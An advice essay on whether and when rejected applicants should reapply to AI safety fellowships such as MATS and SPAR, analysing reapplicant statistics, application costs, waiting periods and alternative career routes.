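A rejected applicant can ask whether they could have written a stronger application using only what was true when they applied. If so, the problem was the application, and they can fix it in time for the next intake. If not, rewriting it won't be enough.

In a hypothetical example, an electrical engineer who works on a power grid applies for an AI governance course. The application says that AI will transform society and that the engineer wants to help organisations use it responsibly. It doesn't mention that the engineer has sent the energy regulator a five-page comment on AI agents in control rooms, or that the regulator is recruiting technical advisers. After being rejected, the engineer spends an evening rewriting the application, without having gained any new skill. The new version opens with the comment and names the adviser job. It says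 the course would help the engineer choose between that job and work on technical standards, and explains how either could limit the control that AI systems have over critical infrastructure.

Now take an invented software engineer at a payments company who applies to the Empirical track at MATS. The application is clear and honest, but the engineer has never done any AI research. Suppose MATS gives it 40 out of 100 for research, 80 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills, and counts the experience as distant from the chosen streams. Under the summer 2026 formula, the composite is:

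0.50 × (40 × 0.60) + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 70 = 50.5

Better writing might raise the soft-skills score to 90, which would add only 3 points. So the engineer spends four months testing whether a published method for catching deceptive answers still works on a newer open-weight model. They publish the code and a write-up that includes the failed attempts, then ask a researcher who gave detailed comments to act as a referee. If the research score rises to 60 and MATS now counts the experience as direct, the composite becomes:

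0.50 × (60 × 1.00) + 0.35 × 80 + 0.15 × 70 = 68.5

Ten of the 18 extra points come from the higher research score, and the other eight come from the closer match to the streams. A project of the same quality on an unrelated subject would have earned much less, so the engineer should read the streams' descriptions before choosing what to work on.

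## Whether reapplying works, how long to wait and when to stop

The best evidence on whether people do better when they apply again comes from MATS, which asked its summer 2026 applicants whether they had applied to an earlier cohort. About a quarter had. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares the two groups:

| Group | People | Ranked by at least one stream | Share |
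|---|---|---|---|
| All returning applicants | 567 | 86 | 15.2% |
| All first-time applicants | 1,633 | 102 | 6.2% |
| Returning, at mentor review (Empirical) | 278 | 72 | 25.9% |
| First-time, at mentor review (Empirical) | 513 | 75 | 14.6% |

Streams ranked returning applicants at 2.4 times the rate of first-timers, but 85% of returning applicants weren't ranked by any stream. If the other 15% received offers at the usual rate of two in three, about one in ten returning applicants got a place, compared with about one in 24 first-timers.

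### Where the advantage came from

MATS's table doesn't support its conclusion that most of the gap comes from the stages before mentor review and that mentors didn't see the two groups very differently. About 49% of returning applicants (278 of 567) reached the review, against 31% of first-timers (513 of 1,633), so returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to get that far. Among those reviewed, they were about 1.8 times as likely to be on a list. The ratio is smaller at mentor review than in the full pool because the full-pool figure combines both advantages.

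A further problem is that the bottom two rows of the table cover 791 people, but according to MATS's stage counts, only 638 applicants who chose the Empirical track reached mentor review, so at least 153 of the 791 never chose that track. If all of those were first-timers, the rate for first-timers who did choose it would be 20.8%, and returning applicants would have been only 1.2 times as likely as first-timers to make a list.

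The 791 are nearly all of the 804 people who reached mentor review in any track, so it makes more sense to count rankings in any track too. On this count, mentors ranked 86 of about 278 returning applicants (31%) and 102 of about 513 first-timers (20%), a ratio of about 1.6. That would mean the early stages and the mentors contributed about equally to the gap.

At mentor review, returning applicants and first-timers had almost the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44). Mentors were probably responding to something the composite missed. Returning applicants may have chosen their streams better or written better answers to the streams' questions, but MATS didn't test either explanation.

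### Why the gap doesn't show that reapplying helps

Reapplicants may succeed more often without having improved, because strong applicants may be more likely to come back. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the first time. 200 of them are strong and have a 25% chance each, while the other 800 have a 2% chance each. About 66 succeed, or 6.6%. If 60% of the strong people who missed out apply again, but only 10% of the others do, the next round gets about 90 strong returning applicants and 78 weaker ones. With their chances unchanged, about 24 of those 168 succeed, or 14%. The difference between 6.6% and 14% is close to the gap at MATS.

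Not all returning applicants had been rejected before, also because the form asked only whether people had applied before, so someone who had turned down an earlier offer would count as returning. MATS didn't record which cohort people had applied to or how far they got, and recommends collecting both in future. It could then compare people who had previously reached the same stage, and see whether those with new research did better than those who sent much the same application.

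For now, the figures fit MATS's assurance that an earlier application doesn't count against anyone. They don't show that a rejected applicant's own chances have risen from 6% to 15%.

### How long to wait

Advice to wait six to twelve months is based on a few rules and the judgement of people who hire. Anthropic asks candidates to wait 12 months unless their experience or skills have materially changed. In an unverified account in Taro's *Software Engineer Interview Experience* (2025), an anonymous candidate says Anthropic's recruiters told them they could reapply in six months. The candidate says they had passed the final interviews and supplied references, so Anthropic may allow a shorter wait for people who get that far, or may have changed its rule since.

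Marius Hobbhahn, who has run hiring rounds at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly writes in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) that anyone rejected without an interview should probably build skills for about six months before trying again. Neel Nanda objected in a comment on the post that six months of study may not produce anything an employer can see, and that a CV is a poor guide anyway. Nanda gets far more information from a ten-hour work task and accepts many people who look mediocre on paper. Nanda suggests that people who keep failing at the CV stage ask a friend with hiring experience to read their application.

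MATS allows a shorter wait of about a month. None of these organisations has published success rates by length of wait, and MATS can't calculate them from a yes-or-no question. Without that data, when someone reapplies matters less than what is new in their application. A month is enough to rewrite an application but rarely enough to finish a research project, so a person who needs one should wait until it's done, even if that takes nine months. SPAR points out that it has different mentors each round, so even the same application gets new readers.

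The consequences of reapplying too early also vary. At MATS, an applicant loses a few hours' work. Anthropic's rule doesn't cover whether a second rejection starts another 12-month wait, but it might, so a candidate relying on the exception should have their new evidence ready before reapplying.

Waiting could mean facing more competition. MATS expected at least as many applicants for autumn 2026 as for the summer. But programs have grown too. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, guessed in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that acceptance rates across the field had stayed roughly constant for two years. Its own fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Waiting a few months to finish good work is therefore unlikely to hurt an applicant's chances much.

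### What applicants report

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* is an account by someone whom MATS had rejected in earlier rounds and who applied again for summer 2024. Twelve mentors invited them to interview and five accepted them. They thought a lack of exciting safety research had held them back in earlier rounds more than applying to too few mentors. Mentors were most interested in two projects on their résumé, one of them on testing AI systems' autonomy at METR. Written answers seemed to matter less, since one offer came from a mentor whose questions they hadn't answered. They turned MATS down for another opportunity.

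Selectors clearly disagreed about the applicant who got into MATS for autumn 2026 through one stream out of nine. Constellation's Astra fellowship and OpenAI's safety fellowship had both turned them down before they got into the MATS stream run by OpenAI's safety team. They thought their essay was the main reason they got an interview. They also had three research papers in mathematics and automated planning, so their acceptance wasn't luck alone.

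Sometimes a rejection is a mistake. In 2025, SPAR told yeedrag that every project had turned them down. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag then got in touch, surprised that they weren't in the program. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after speaking to Kairos, which runs SPAR. A polite query is worthwhile if a rejection contradicts what a mentor has said. yeedrag was later rejected by MATS and accepted by Astra and ERA.

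Other people never get in. One person, replying on a forum to an undergraduate who had been rejected everywhere, said they had failed to get every AI safety fellowship they had applied for over at least five years. They also said they advised decision-makers at major technology organisations on AI safety, and that politicians had cited their work in parliament twice in the past year. If that is accurate, the rejections were a poor guide to whether this person could contribute, though the selectors may have been right that a fellowship didn't suit someone at that career stage.

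*Honest take on AI safety programs* is by someone who has been rejected by almost every program they applied to and is still applying. A mentor for a SPAR project rejected them, but the mentor's work task gave them the idea for a paper that they presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Reading for another program's application led to a second workshop paper. Applications can be useful in themselves if the applicant keeps and develops the work.

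These accounts don't show how often reapplying works, because people tend to write them after they get in. *Not knowing how this ends* is an exception. Its author left a 20-year career in aviation in September 2025 and has since had a steady stream of rejections, with little indication of why. They can't tell whether they lack expertise, present themselves badly or are facing very strong competition.

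People who give up are even less likely to write about it, and data on returning applicants leaves them out. An organiser of a student AI safety club describes a friend who spent more than two hours applying to the club's introductory fellowship, was rejected, and went into ordinary machine-learning engineering instead.

### What repeated applications cost

The applicant with five MATS offers logged 31 hours on that round, which they thought was unusually high because they had so many interviews. The autumn 2026 fellow spent 35 to 40 hours but thought that about 24 would have been enough. yeedrag spent about 60 hours applying to seven programs, including 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application and three and a half on a successful one to ERA.

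Applicants spend most of these hours after the first screen. Someone whom MATS rejects at that stage has spent a few hours, so applications with little chance of success take less time than the totals suggest. Applicants who repeatedly reach work tests and interviews but are then rejected lose the most time, but they also have the best reason to keep applying.

Pivotal offers a calculator for deciding whether an application is worth the time. In simplified form:

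expected value = P × (pay and benefits + other value of the place − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

P is the chance of getting in. Pivotal's invented undergraduate has a 2% chance. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in pay and benefits and another £8,000 in contacts, mentoring and impact, and it would replace £3,000 of part-time work. The application takes four hours at £20 an hour, and Pivotal counts £10 for what the applicant learns. The result is:

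0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80 = £180

On these numbers, applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 0.6%. But an applicant replied that a few exceptional people are probably likely to get in, while most others have almost no chance. Many people could then be below 0.6% without knowing it. The applicant also pointed out that the alternative is often another application with better odds, that most rejections come without feedback, and that a long run of them is demoralising.

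Pivotal replied that people can include the unpleasantness of applying in the value they put on their time. Someone who hates applying might value their time at £200 an hour. The undergraduate's four hours would then cost £800, and the £180 gain would become a £540 loss. So discouragement can make even a short application not worth submitting.

A second application to the same program takes less time because the applicant can reuse old answers, but they learn less from another unexplained rejection than they did from the first. If nothing about the application has changed, the main reasons to send it again are new mentors or a different set of competitors.

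### The complaint that the field encourages too many people

Sceptics argue that organisations keep urging people to enter a field that can't take them. At a BlueDot panel in May 2026 on the field's need for generalists, some attendees who had recently been rejected from a new residency for generalists asked how recruiters could be so short of people and yet so selective. A commenter on *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for* questions why the effective altruism movement spends so much on helping people into careers that already have too many applicants.

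An organisation may badly need people who can lead projects and still have no use for another hundred beginners, because beginners need supervision. Commenters on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) disagree about whether money or mentors are the main limit, but either shortage would leave most newcomers without a place. Telling all of them to improve and reapply can't solve this, because if everyone improves, the standard rises and most of them still miss out.

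*Stop Applying* asks organisations to say how many people applied in the past and whether they would really consider someone without the listed qualifications, which would help applicants decide for themselves whether to apply. It also asks for first-stage forms that take under 15 minutes.

### Other routes

Some alternatives to reapplying are other programs. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, the survey of rejection letters, sorts programs into a grid by subject and readiness. The lowest row includes activities that need no one's permission, such as weekend hackathons, local reading groups and answering a government consultation. The rows above it cover introductory courses, then mentored research programs, then the most competitive fellowships. The grid is rough, and one commenter thought it was "wild" to put SPAR on the same level as ERA, but it is useful for someone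 who has been applying only to the top row. People with particular experience may do better with a specialist program. Jacob suggests several to people rejected from the Lateral Workshop, including a bootcamp for security professionals and a week for would-be founders.

*Stop Applying* recommends starting the work directly instead of applying. Its author spent about seven months of 2025 mainly on applications and found it discouraging. They now advise people to choose a risk they want to reduce, find out who is already working on it, and offer those people specific help. A supporter of the post gives the example of Bryce Robertson, a volunteer who did so well that he was put in charge of the organisation he was helping.

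This is good advice for a person with savings and some knowledge of the field. The author limits it to people with a financial safety net, and commenters warn that others have felt pressure to leave jobs or degrees they couldn't afford to leave. One commenter suggests having enough money to last at least six months longer than the plan requires. Another has worked full-time without a salary for five years and has spent most of their savings. People with a job can often find four to eight hours a week for a project, which is a much safer way to start. Policy advocacy is harder to begin alone because an inexperienced advocate can do harm.

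A small grant can pay for a project's costs, but it won't replace a salary. In its first few months, BlueDot Impact's rapid grants program made 77 grants totaling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing and access to AI models. BlueDot has since raised the maximum to $10,000 and aims to decide in about five working days. It looks for projects already in progress that are held back by a specific cost. Applicants should also be part of BlueDot's community, for example as course participants or facilitators.

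The last option is to take a job elsewhere. *Rejected from all the EA jobs you applied for* describes two people who couldn't find work at effective altruism organisations, spent three or four years building skills in other jobs, and then came back. One is now a communications lead, and the other directs research at an animal advocacy think tank. Neither went into AI safety, so their cases show only that this can work in neighbouring fields. Three or four years is also a long time for anyone who expects AI to transform the world sooner.

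The advice to build skills elsewhere is less helpful to people who have already done so. One commenter with more than nine years' experience found that organisations seemed to prefer younger people with better connections in the movement. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. For people like these, a job that applies their existing expertise to AI, such as in a regulator or a security team, may be a better aim than a research fellowship designed for people starting out.

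### When to stop

No set number of rejections shows that someone should stop applying. In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, someone who knows nothing else about themselves has a 20% chance of being one of the strong ones. After three rejections, that falls to about 10%, and their chance of succeeding next time falls from 6.6% to about 4.3%. Three rejections are weak evidence against an applicant when almost everyone gets rejected.

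The stage at which someone is rejected is more informative than the number of rejections. A person who failed the first screen on one attempt and reached interviews on the next is probably getting closer. Someone who has added a finished project and a good referee, applied to suitable streams, and still failed the first screen two or three times should probably try a different kind of role. If nothing has changed between attempts, the results give little evidence about whether a better application would succeed, and the applicant should change something before spending more time.

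Applicants may stop earlier because they run out of money or morale. One South African applicant applied to seven fellowships while still employed and resigned only after getting into MATS, so each rejection did much less harm than it would to someone living on savings.

When Hobbhahn applied for safety jobs in 2022, he chose a "default path" of independent research and study to follow if every application failed. He then dropped any organisation he liked less than that path, which left five or six. He estimated his chance at each at 5% to 20%, and his chance of at least one offer at about half. He reached several final rounds but got no offers, and later thought the organisations had been right because the people they chose were clearly a better fit. Having a plan he was happy with had made him worry less about rejection. Someone who can't name an acceptable alternative should find one before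 applying again.
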